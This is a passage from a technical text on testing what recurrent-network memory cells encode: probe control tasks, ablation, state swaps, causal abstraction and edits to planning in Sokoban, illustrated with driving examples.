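Retraining from other random seeds, which give different starting weights, shows whether the match was peculiar to one network. Cell 134 in a second network has no particular relation to cell 134 in the first, so the researcher has to search all 512 cells again, and should expect the best of them to match fairly well by chance. The result would be convincing if nearly every retrained network contained a cell that passed the same test, with the same label, on a new run. Even then, the networks have all learned from the same data and may share the same mistake.

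### Control tasks for probes

A probe predicts a feature from the whole hidden state, so it can find accidental matches much more easily than a search through single cells. A linear probe on 512 cells has more weights than a 400-frame run has frames, so it can generally fit any labels for that run perfectly, including random ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this freedom in probes of ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict the grammatical category of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe and a small neural network did almost equally well on the real task, scoring 97.2%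 and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points.

In a driving run, a probe could memorise frame numbers instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind on language models, where the outcome the probes predict is more common at some positions in a chain of reasoning than at others. One control gives every position its own random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

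The second control would suit the pedestrian network. Given many runs with stops of different lengths, a researcher could shuffle the labels "waiting" and "walking" among the runs at each frame number. A probe that only counts frames would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, but one that detects waiting would do worse.

Later work has questioned how to choose and interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but it always has the same label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper pointed the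 other way. The paper questions the assumption that the hidden state can't help a probe with a control task when the labels are random. In driving, a hidden state that clearly records elapsed time could make the frame-number control easy for any probe, so a small gap between the real and control scores would not necessarily mean that the probe was too powerful.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that also counts the effort the prediction takes, in bits, and reports that it does not need the tuning that selectivity requires. But the control task remains in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes.

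### Features that always occur together

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a second objection to the action-value studies, unrelated to drift. They simulated a learner that adjusted its probability of choosing each option directly, without calculating action values. Yet 38% of the neurons that encoded this probability passed the standard test for action-value neurons. Swapping sessions would not reliably remove them, because their match with the estimated values is real, since the learner more often chooses an option that yields more reward.

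To separate the two explanations, they mixed the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, so that the sum of the two options' values varied independently of the difference between them. The probability of choosing an option depends on the difference, whereas the value of a single option contributes to both. When they required a neuron to track both the sum and the difference, 32% of the action-value neurons passed, but only 5% of the neurons that encoded choice probability did. Shin and colleagues made a similar comparison in real neurons and found that many carried a mixture of these signals, so a single label might not fit them.

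This solution works only if one feature sometimes appears without the other. In the invented kerb example, a few clips showed the studded paving without a pedestrian, or the reverse. If the paving were instead visible always and only when a pedestrian stops, the curves for the two features would be identical, and so would every score that compares them with a cell. Shifting the data, swapping runs, retraining the network or recording another million clips of the same kind would still give the same result for both. To tell which feature the cell tracks, a researcher has to show the network a scene that contains only one of them.

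## Removing a cell: ablation

A cell's value may track the presence of a stopped pedestrian in every new run without affecting the planned path. To test whether the network uses the cell, researchers ablate it, which means they fix it at a value that doesn't depend on the current scene. They then run the network again on the same frames and compare the outputs. If the output changes, the cell has a causal role in those frames. If it stays the same, the network may not use the cell, or other cells may hold the same information.

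### Which value and which frames

The network's equations need a number for every cell, so ablation always replaces the cell's value with another. Researchers usually choose zero, the cell's average over many drives, or its value at another moment.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but some cells never come near it. The average can be just as unusual. For example, a cell that alternates between 0.9 and −0.9 averages 0, which it only passes through. A value from another moment is one the cell has actually held, but it carries information about that moment. Copying in a value from an empty street removes the cell's information about the pedestrian but also adds information about the empty street. Repeating the test with many randomly chosen moments makes the result depend less on any one of them.

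The choice of replacement value can change the result considerably. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing numbers of units from image-recognition networks and found that replacing them with their averages did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. Units in those networks can't go below zero and probably output exactly zero for many images, so the rest of the network would have been trained to work with that value.

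In an LSTM, researchers also have to choose whether to zero the cell state $c$ or the output $h$. Setting $h$ to zero stops the cell from affecting the output layer and the other cells' gates, but $c$ keeps updating. A cell state of 0.72 with a forget gate of 0.95 still contributes 0.68 to the next frame's state, so the memory can affect the network again when the intervention ends. Setting $c$ to zero erases the memory and also makes $h$ zero, because tanh(0) is 0.

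The length of the ablation also matters. If it lasts only one frame, the gates may write the same information back in the next. Ablating the cell for the whole run removes everything else the cell does and gives the other cells time to drift from their normal values. For a cell that supposedly registers a pedestrian waiting to cross, the natural window runs from when the pedestrian stops until the crossing begins.

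### Two cells that mislead

A hypothetical planner computes its speed in metres per second as 6 + 20(A − B), where A and B are the values of two cells. In every recorded drive, both cells stay between 0.6 and 0.8, average 0.70 and never differ by more than 0.1, so the planned speed is always between 4 and 8. In the frame of interest, A is 0.75, B is 0.70 and the speed is 7. We call these cells balanced.

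Another planner has two duplicate cells. Both are 0.8 when a pedestrian is waiting, which happens in one frame in ten, and 0 otherwise, so each averages 0.08. The planner sets the speed to 4 metres per second if the cells total more than 0.5, and to 7 otherwise. In the frame of interest, a pedestrian is waiting.

| Intervention | Speed with balanced cells | Speed with duplicate cells |
|---|---|---|
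| None | 7 | 4 |
| A set to zero | −8 | 4 |
| B set to zero | 21 | 4 |
| Both set to zero | 6 | 7 |
| A set to its average | 6 | 4 |
| B set to its average | 7 | 4 |
| Both set to their averages | 6 | 7 |

With A set to zero, the first planner's command is to reverse at 8 metres per second, and with B set to zero, it is to drive at 76 km/h. Each cell looks vital because removing it alone leaves the other uncancelled, a state the network never otherwise reaches. Setting both to zero does far less harm than setting only one to zero. Removing the duplicate cells one at a time misleads in the opposite direction, because each looks useless although together they are the only reason the planner slows down.

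Duplication of this kind is common in trained networks. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which removing a readable unit had a negligible effect on the next word, and attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance". The paper recommends instead removing the direction that carries the feature, where a direction is a weighted combination of all the units. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)v$, which deletes the feature from every unit that carries it along $v$.

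Even removing a direction can fail to reveal what a network uses. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same formula at every time step to recurrent networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a display. The directions came from regressions that predict each task variable from the hidden state, yet removing any one direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The remaining option is to remove whole groups of cells, but a network of 512 cells already has 130,816 possible pairs, so it would help to know in advance which cells matter.

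### Predicting which cells matter

Hasani and colleagues tried to predict this from the step and sine-wave tests on isolated cells described earlier. They recorded how far each cell's output moved after the step and how long it took to settle. They also recorded the size and frequency of its response to the sine wave, and how closely that response followed the input. They expected the cells with the largest responses to contribute most to the network's decisions.

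To check this, the researchers trained a 128-cell LSTM on each of four datasets, none involving driving. They then ranked the cells by their responses and removed them one at a time.

| Data | Task | Result of removing single cells |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fed in as a sequence of pixels | Name the digit | Cells with large responses did the most damage |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa | Forecast | Cells with large responses did the most damage |
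| S&P 500 share prices | Forecast | Most responses were weak; cells at the extremes of the ranking did more damage |
| Protein sequences | Predict the local structure | The error was about the same whichever cell was missing |

In the share-price network, the nine or so cells with the largest sine responses stood out for the damage caused by removing them. Ranking the cells by step response gave a less sharp separation, with removal causing more damage for roughly the first 40 cells and the last 30.

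Hasani and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that the protein result is also a success. They count it as one because the cells' responses had suggested roughly equal contributions. But the size of the sine response was 0.68 ± 0.22 across the protein cells, nearly as varied as the 0.73 ± 0.30 for the digits and far more varied than the 0.27 ± 0.04 for carbon dioxide. If large responses mark important cells, removing different protein cells should have had quite different effects. The flat result looks more like that of the duplicate cells in the table above, where removing any one makes no difference. Overfitting may also contribute, since Hasani and colleagues found that the protein network overfitted heavily as they added cells.

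They also varied the size of the networks from 32 to 320 cells. On every dataset, the size of a cell's sine response fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of cells. They conclude that each cell contributes less in a larger network. If so, single-cell ablation becomes less sensitive as networks grow, although the 1/N result comes from isolated cells, not ablations.

The experiment shows that a few simple measurements can sometimes identify cells that the network relies on. But it measured damage as error over the whole task, and the cells had no labels to test. Hasani and colleagues also don't report what value they put in place of a removed cell, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar states, as with the balanced cells.

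### Two cells for singular and plural

An experiment on grammar comes much closer to testing a label. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network with two layers of 650 cells each that had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to agree with "boy" although "cars" is closer, so the network must carry the subject's number past another noun. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 cells to zero, one at a time.

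Cells 776 and 988 stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where removing the cell lowered it by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |

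Without cell 776, the network can no longer keep track of a plural subject when a singular noun comes between it and the verb, but it still handles singular subjects. Removing cell 988 instead makes it lose track of singular subjects when a plural noun intervenes, while plural subjects are unaffected. These were the only two cells whose removal consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance (50%). The main findings also held in networks trained from other random seeds.

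A general disturbance is unlikely to have produced this pattern. If setting a cell to zero had simply put the network into an unfamiliar state, it should have harmed singular and plural sentences alike. Cell 988's gates may explain the difference. They let the cell store a value when the subject is singular but little when it is plural, so zero is probably close to its ordinary value in plural sentences.

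The measured effect of removing a cell also depended on the test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing cell 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing cell 988 had no comparable effect. Testing only on natural text would have missed cell 988. Testing a driving model on recorded drives could miss a cell in the same way if the drives contain few of the scenes in which it matters.

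Lakretz and colleagues also found redundancy. When the verb followed the subject directly or after an adverb or two, removing any single cell did no noticeable harm. Ten other cells tracked the grammatical number of the most recent noun, which is enough for these sentences. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on them significantly more than removing ten random cells. The researchers tested 1,000 random sets as a control, because removing any ten cells might do some damage.

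### Selective units and average accuracy

It is tempting to assume that a cell with a clear label must be an important one. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this on image-recognition networks, which are not recurrent. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

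Selective units were no more important than the others. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers.

But Morcos and colleagues measured damage to the network's overall performance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at each class separately in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only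 0.06 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes afterwards is a search, and some class will always do worst. The bedroom result is still convincing because the damaged classes fit what the unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to cause larger losses in the worst class, even though it caused smaller losses overall. The two papers report consistent results for average accuracy but differ on whether it is the right thing to measure.

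If a memory cell is labelled correctly, removing it should impair particular outputs and leave others intact, so a specific deficit is stronger evidence for the label than a general loss of accuracy. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can reveal what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Another network might do the same task with the information spread over hundreds of cells.

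### Ablation in navigation and driving

The closest match to a "stops before crossing" cell comes from a simulated animal. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained an agent with 512 recurrent units to run along a track of length 200 and stop between positions 95 and 105. On half the trials, no signal marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position from its own speed.

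Hawes and Nolan cut one unit's influence on the rest of the recurrent network, left its connection to the output in place, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They gave the network the same inputs each time. Units with similar activity along the track could have very different effects, so a plot of activity would not have identified the important ones. When they selected units by measured effect, changing fewer than 2% of the network's units, about ten at most, shifted the stopping place predictably. They used randomly chosen units as a comparison. Selecting units by their contribution to the main patterns of activity worked less well and required larger groups.

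They also checked whether ablation might hurt performance simply by putting the network in an unfamiliar state. In one test, they held a single pattern of activity across all the units at zero. This pattern accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity, but without it performance on trials with no signal fell by 93%. The network's activity stayed in the region it normally visits, and individual units stayed within their usual range, so an unfamiliar state is unlikely to explain the drop. Increasing all the recurrent weights by 10% also ruined performance, but it pushed the activity far outside that region.

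Other work on navigation removes more than single cells. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a simulated drone with an LSTM completed a training course that ended with ten intruding aircraft, while one without memory could not keep up. This is good evidence that the task requires memory, but it doesn't show which cells matter. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a narrower test, which randomises only the parts of the hidden state that correlate with an agent's behaviour and measures how long the agent takes to settle on an efficient route.

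Recent experiments on driving mostly change something other than a memory cell. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a planner's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features responded more strongly when the researchers added a pedestrian, stop sign or red light to the image, and amplifying those features tended to increase braking. This is good evidence that the features can influence braking, but it doesn't establish that the planner needs any one of them, since other features might produce the same braking without it.

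*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) describes removing inputs from iPad, the single-frame planner. Removing the rear camera did not change the activity of the planner's features, so the planner apparently makes little use of that camera. The same method could show which camera a memory cell depends on, but researchers have to remove the cell itself to learn what it affects.

### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

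In driving, the size of an ablation's effect also depends on whether the car acts on the altered output. Suppose that removing a cell pushes a car 2 centimetres further to one side at every step. In an open-loop test, the error would stay at 2 centimetres. In closed loop, three cars with this error could end up in quite different places:

- If the car corrects 10% of its offset at each step, it settles 20 centimetres from its normal path.
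- If it corrects nothing, it is 2 metres off after 100 steps.
- If each offset makes the next one 2% larger, it is more than 6 metres off after 100 steps.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in agents that play video games and navigate mazes. They ran each agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in one run, and tracked the gap $\delta$ between the runs. Their measure is the average of $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$, which is negative if the gap shrinks. For a single disturbance, it would be about −0.11 for the car that corrects 10% of its offset, 0 for the car that corrects nothing, and 0.02 for the car whose offset grows.

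Trained agents had negative values and untrained networks had positive ones. When Li and colleagues disturbed an agent's hidden state or its surroundings, the agent soon returned to its usual cycle. But these agents had settled into repeating the same task, and a car crossing a city has no such cycle to return to. An ablation that lasts for many frames also keeps disturbing the model, whereas a single disturbance ends at once.

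The network can also correct errors internally. When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed signal for one step, the network's estimate of its position went wrong and then recovered on the next step. The error from a one-frame ablation could disappear in the same way before it affected the steering.

An open-loop test is better for finding a cell's causal role because the intact and ablated networks receive identical images. In closed loop, each network steers its own car and the two soon receive different images, so a cell's activity may change merely because the view has changed. But only a closed-loop test shows whether the ablation affects the driving, so researchers need both.

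### A test for a "stops before crossing" cell

Suppose one of a recurrent planner's 512 cells is active when a pedestrian has stopped at the kerb and is about to cross. The planner is most likely to rely on this cell when a van then hides the pedestrian, because the camera no longer shows them. If the label is correct, the planner without this cell should drive too fast in those scenes and normally elsewhere.

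A researcher could test this as follows:

1. Write down the label, the prediction and the frames to change before running anything. The window opens when the pedestrian stops and closes when the crossing begins.
2. Replace the cell state with values from runs along the same street, at the same speed, with nobody at the kerb. Repeat with the cell's average and with zero, and check that the rest of the hidden state stays within its usual range.
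3. Record the change in planned speed, $\Delta v$, on fixed video, and calculate the specific deficit $S=\overline{\Delta v}_{\text{waiting}}-\overline{\Delta v}_{\text{other}}$, where the bars mark averages over scenes with and without a waiting pedestrian.
4. Do the same for the other 511 cells.
5. Remove all the cells that fit the label together, and compare the result with 1,000 random groups of the same size.
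6. Repeat the main comparison in a simulator, with the planner driving, and record whether the car gives way and how close it comes to the pedestrian.

If removing a cell raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second when someone is waiting and by 0.2 otherwise, $S$ is 2.8. If removing it raises the speed by 3 everywhere, $S$ is 0, however much the removal damages the driving. The $S$ values of the other cells show how large $S$ tends to be when the label doesn't apply. If the chosen cell were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of ranking first.

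Some comparison cells are worth examining closely, especially those that resemble the kerb cell in average activity and output weights but have no link to pedestrians. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses a control of this kind. Suppressing a few named units stopped the network from switching between two states, but suppressing other units did not. A cell that seems to track red lights would be another useful comparison. If removing it affected the model's response to red lights but not to pedestrians, and removing the kerb cell did the reverse, the pair would resemble cells 776 and 988.

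The other scenes should include cases that distinguish the label from rival explanations of what the cell tracks. The table gives the expected effect on planned speed of removing the cell. One of the rivals is the studded paving from the earlier kerb example.

| Scene | Cell registers a stopped pedestrian | Cell registers paving | Cell slows the car for any reason | Removal disturbs the whole network |
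|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stops at a plain kerb, then a van hides the kerb | faster | no change | faster | erratic |
| Studded paving with nobody there, then a van hides it | no change | faster | no change | erratic |
| Pedestrian walks past without stopping | no change | no change | no change | erratic |
| Red light | no change | no change | faster | erratic |

Cell 134's network predicts a pedestrian's view and doesn't drive, so the researcher would measure the error in the predicted image instead of the speed.

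If removing the cell has no effect but removing the group does, the information is redundant, and the label should apply to the group. Removing the cell might also cause a clear deficit on fixed video that disappears when the planner drives, perhaps because the car reaches the van, sees the pedestrian again and brakes in time. The cell would then causally affect the planned speed, but the car could give way safely without it.

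## Writing to the memory: perturbing and swapping hidden states

Ablation can show that a model's output depends on a cell, but it reveals little about what the cell's values mean. Writing a chosen value into the cell is a more demanding test. If a high value means "pedestrian is about to cross", writing one while someone walks along the pavement should make the model predict a crossing, and writing a low value while someone is about to step off the kerb should cancel the prediction.

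Writing to the memory can also reveal cells that ablation misses. In the last section's planner, which has two duplicate cells, removing one of them while a pedestrian waits changes nothing. But writing 0.8 into either cell on an empty street slows the car.

Removing a cell can also change a model's predictions even when writing to it does not. Suppose a model predicts a crossing only if the cell is high and the camera shows a pedestrian. Removing the cell would stop all such predictions, but writing a high value to it when the street is empty would have no effect. A researcher who tested only empty streets would wrongly conclude that the cell has no causal role.

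### A swap between two runs

A value picked by hand may be one that the cell never takes, so researchers usually copy a value from another run, which is called a state swap. The run that supplies the value is the source, and the run that receives it is the base.

In an invented example, a model forecasts whether a pedestrian will cross in the next two seconds. It has two cells, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and computes the probability of crossing as $\sigma(6h_1+2h_2-4)$. The first cell, $h_1$, is labelled "about to cross."

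| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: pedestrian about to cross | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Base: pedestrian walking along the pavement | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Source with $h_1$ from the base | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.4 | 0.08 |

Both swaps change the forecast as expected from the label. Copying both cells into the base run would raise the sum by 5.2, and copying $h_1$ alone raises it by 4.8, so $h_1$ accounts for most of the difference between the two runs. Copying the whole hidden state is also a useful check in larger models. If the output still doesn't change, the model is relying on the current image, and swapping single cells in that frame is pointless.

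One pair of runs proves little, so the researcher repeats the swap on many pairs and counts how often the output comes out as the label predicts. These are invented results for 400 swaps:

| Base run | Source of the copied value | Forecast that the label predicts | Swaps as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along | About to cross | Crossing | 84 of 100 |
| About to cross | Walking along | No crossing | 71 of 100 |
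| About to cross | Another run, about to cross | Crossing | 97 of 100 |
| Walking along | Another run, walking along | No crossing | 98 of 100 |

In total, 350 of 400 swaps pass, or 87.5%. This overstates the result, because a cell with no effect on the output would pass almost every swap in the last two rows and score about 50% overall. In the first two rows, where the forecast should change, the pass rate is 77.5%. The researcher should report that figure separately, along with the scores of other cells.

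Even a perfect score would not show what the cell tracks in the street. If studded paving is visible in every source clip with a pedestrian about to cross, a cell that responds only to paving would score just as well. The researcher can test for this by copying the cell's value from a clip that shows the paving but no people. If the model then predicts a crossing, the cell does affect the prediction, but it was wrong to label it as tracking pedestrians about to cross.

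### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a formal account of what such swaps test. They point out that we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since we have all its weights and equations, but that these facts don't give anyone much understanding. So they ask when a simple algorithm, stated in terms people understand, is a faithful simplification of the network.

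In the crossing example, the simple algorithm has one intermediate variable, $X$, which is "yes" if the pedestrian is about to cross and "no" otherwise. The scene determines $X$, and $X$ determines the forecast. An alignment between the algorithm and the network specifies which part of the hidden state corresponds to $X$ and which of its values count as "yes" or "no". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing $X$ in the algorithm always produces the same forecast as making the matching change in the network.

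Swaps measure how nearly this holds. Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the simple algorithm and $Z$ the part of the hidden state aligned with $X$. For $n$ pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=M_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\big]$$

The arrow means the variable takes the value it has when the input is $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the two forecasts agree and 0 if they don't. The formula gives the share of cases in which they agree, which was 87.5% in the example. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower figure measures how good the approximation is.

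The accuracy depends on which inputs the researcher tests, as the paving example shows, and on how complex the alignment is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an arbitrarily complex alignment can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% accuracy on a language task using networks with random weights. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the alignment is simple, such as one that maps a variable to a single cell or direction.

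### Editing a memory that keeps changing

A recurrent network updates its hidden state at every frame, so an edit may not last. Suppose a swap raises an LSTM's cell state from 0.1 to 0.9. If the forget gate stays at 0.95, about 0.62 of the added 0.8 remains after five frames. If it stays at 0.3, only about 0.002 remains. The gates may also write the old information back, as they may after a one-frame ablation. An edit to the output $h$ fades even faster, because it leaves the cell state unchanged.

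If a researcher edits a hidden state once and the forecast is still different ten frames later, that is evidence that the network stores the edited value and uses it as memory. Repeating the edit at every frame shows only that the output responds to the value.

The other cells can also mask the effect of a swap. After the swap, one cell holds information from a run in which the pedestrian is about to cross, while the rest hold information about someone walking along. They may outweigh the edited cell in the output layer or change its contents through the gates, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Copying larger and larger groups of cells would show how much of the state has to change before the forecast does.

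An edit may also create a state that never otherwise occurs. Even in a swap, where each value comes from a real run, the combination may be new. If the "about to cross" cell is high only when a second cell for "somebody in view" is active, copying its high value into a run on an empty street creates a state the network has never processed, and the output may be meaningless. Choosing pairs of clips that differ as little as possible apart from the labelled feature helps to avoid this. The researcher can also measure how far each edited state is from the nearest recorded one and compare this with the usual distance between recorded states.

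### Features spread over many cells

The right thing to swap may not be a cell at all. Geiger and colleagues describe it as typical for a network to spread a concept over many units, each of which also contributes to other concepts. The concept then corresponds to a direction $v$. If $v$ has length 1, its value in a hidden state $h$ is $h\cdot v$, and a swap along it changes the base state $h_b$ to

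$$h_b'=h_b+\big((h_s-h_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where $h_s$ is the source state. For example, let $v=(0.6, 0.8)$, $h_s=(0.7, 0.9)$ and $h_b=(0.2, 0.1)$. The values along $v$ are 1.14 and 0.20, so the swap adds 0.94 times $v$ and gives $(0.76, 0.85)$. Anything that the two cells encode at right angles to $v$ stays as it was in the base run.

One way to find such a direction is to use the weights of a linear probe, but the probe is trained only to predict, so it can give weight to cells that the network ignores. Distributed alignment search instead adjusts the direction, or a subspace of several directions, until swaps along it produce the expected outputs as often as possible. Because the search optimizes for successful swaps, researchers need to test the result on new pairs of runs.

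A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It reconstructs the hidden state $x$ as $x\approx Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction for one feature and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's strength. The vector $z$ is longer than $x$ and mostly zeros. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-Dz\|^2$, and one common version keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Someone still has to work out what each feature tracks, with the same risk of accidental matches as in a search through cells.

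### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

A swap along a direction can produce exactly the predicted output even if the network never uses that direction when it runs normally. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It arises when the direction combines two parts of the state. One part correlates with the feature but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on real data.

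In an invented example, a model has three cells, $C$, $D$ and $M$, and the probability of crossing is $\sigma(6C+12M-3)$. $M$ has a large weight but is 0 in every ordinary run, so only $C$ changes the output in those runs. $D$ copies $C$, but no later computation depends on it. The researcher swaps hidden states along a direction made of equal parts of $D$ and $M$.

| Run | $C$ | $D$ | $M$ | Probability of crossing |
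|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: about to cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Base: walking along | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The source and base differ along this direction because of $D$, and the swap spreads the difference equally over $D$ and $M$. That pushes $M$ to a value it never normally has, which raises the probability to 0.95. Although $C$ is not part of the direction, the researcher would seem to have found where the network stores "about to cross".

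Ablation would not expose the mistake. Deleting the same direction from the source run sets $M$ to −0.5 and lowers the probability to 0.05, which again fits the label. Two other checks would expose it, because swapping $D$ alone or $M$ alone has no effect, and swapping along the direction puts $M$ far outside its recorded range. These checks are harder with hundreds of cells, since the correlated and dormant parts may be directions rather than single cells. Makelov and colleagues consider it likely that a large hidden state contains weakly active directions of this kind. They also show that if a single direction can mislead in this way, so can a subspace of several.

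Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept also count as illusions under it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly over what counts as an "illusion", and the arithmetic above holds whichever side is right. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often move a network's state away from the states that occur naturally. They distinguish harmless shifts, which don't affect the behaviour under study, from shifts that activate dormant pathways. So an unusual state alone doesn't invalidate a swap, but the researcher needs to check that it isn't producing the result.

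### Altering the plans of a Sokoban player

The best evidence that researchers can read a recurrent memory and then rewrite it comes from the puzzle game Sokoban rather than from driving. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Two research groups studied networks of the same design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which learned the game by trial and error. The network has three LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board and stores 32 numbers for every square, one for each of its 32 channels.

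In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

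To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of movement to the memory of a square at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

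| Plan edited | Directions used | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained directions worked much better, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. For the player's route, success varied so widely among the five random sets that, in each layer, at least one set must have worked in over 40% of levels. Because only two routes were available, any disturbance that spoils the short one may leave the long one as the easiest way to finish. The box results in layer 3 are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

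Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every step. Their experiment therefore shows that the network's behaviour follows the edited plan while the edits continue, but not that the network would retain the plan once the edits stop.

### Edits on ordinary levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on hard levels from a standard collection. Simply adding the probe's direction was not precise enough there. They instead made the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that would raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

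$$h'=h+\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)\,\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}$$

where $p$ holds the probe's weights. They also set the scores for all other directions to zero. The first column of results below is the F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. The others give the share of edits that changed the player's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best-case success |
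|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted quite well, with an F1 score of 74, but editing the memory along its direction almost never had the intended effect. This result from a single network shows that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that its direction plays a causal role.

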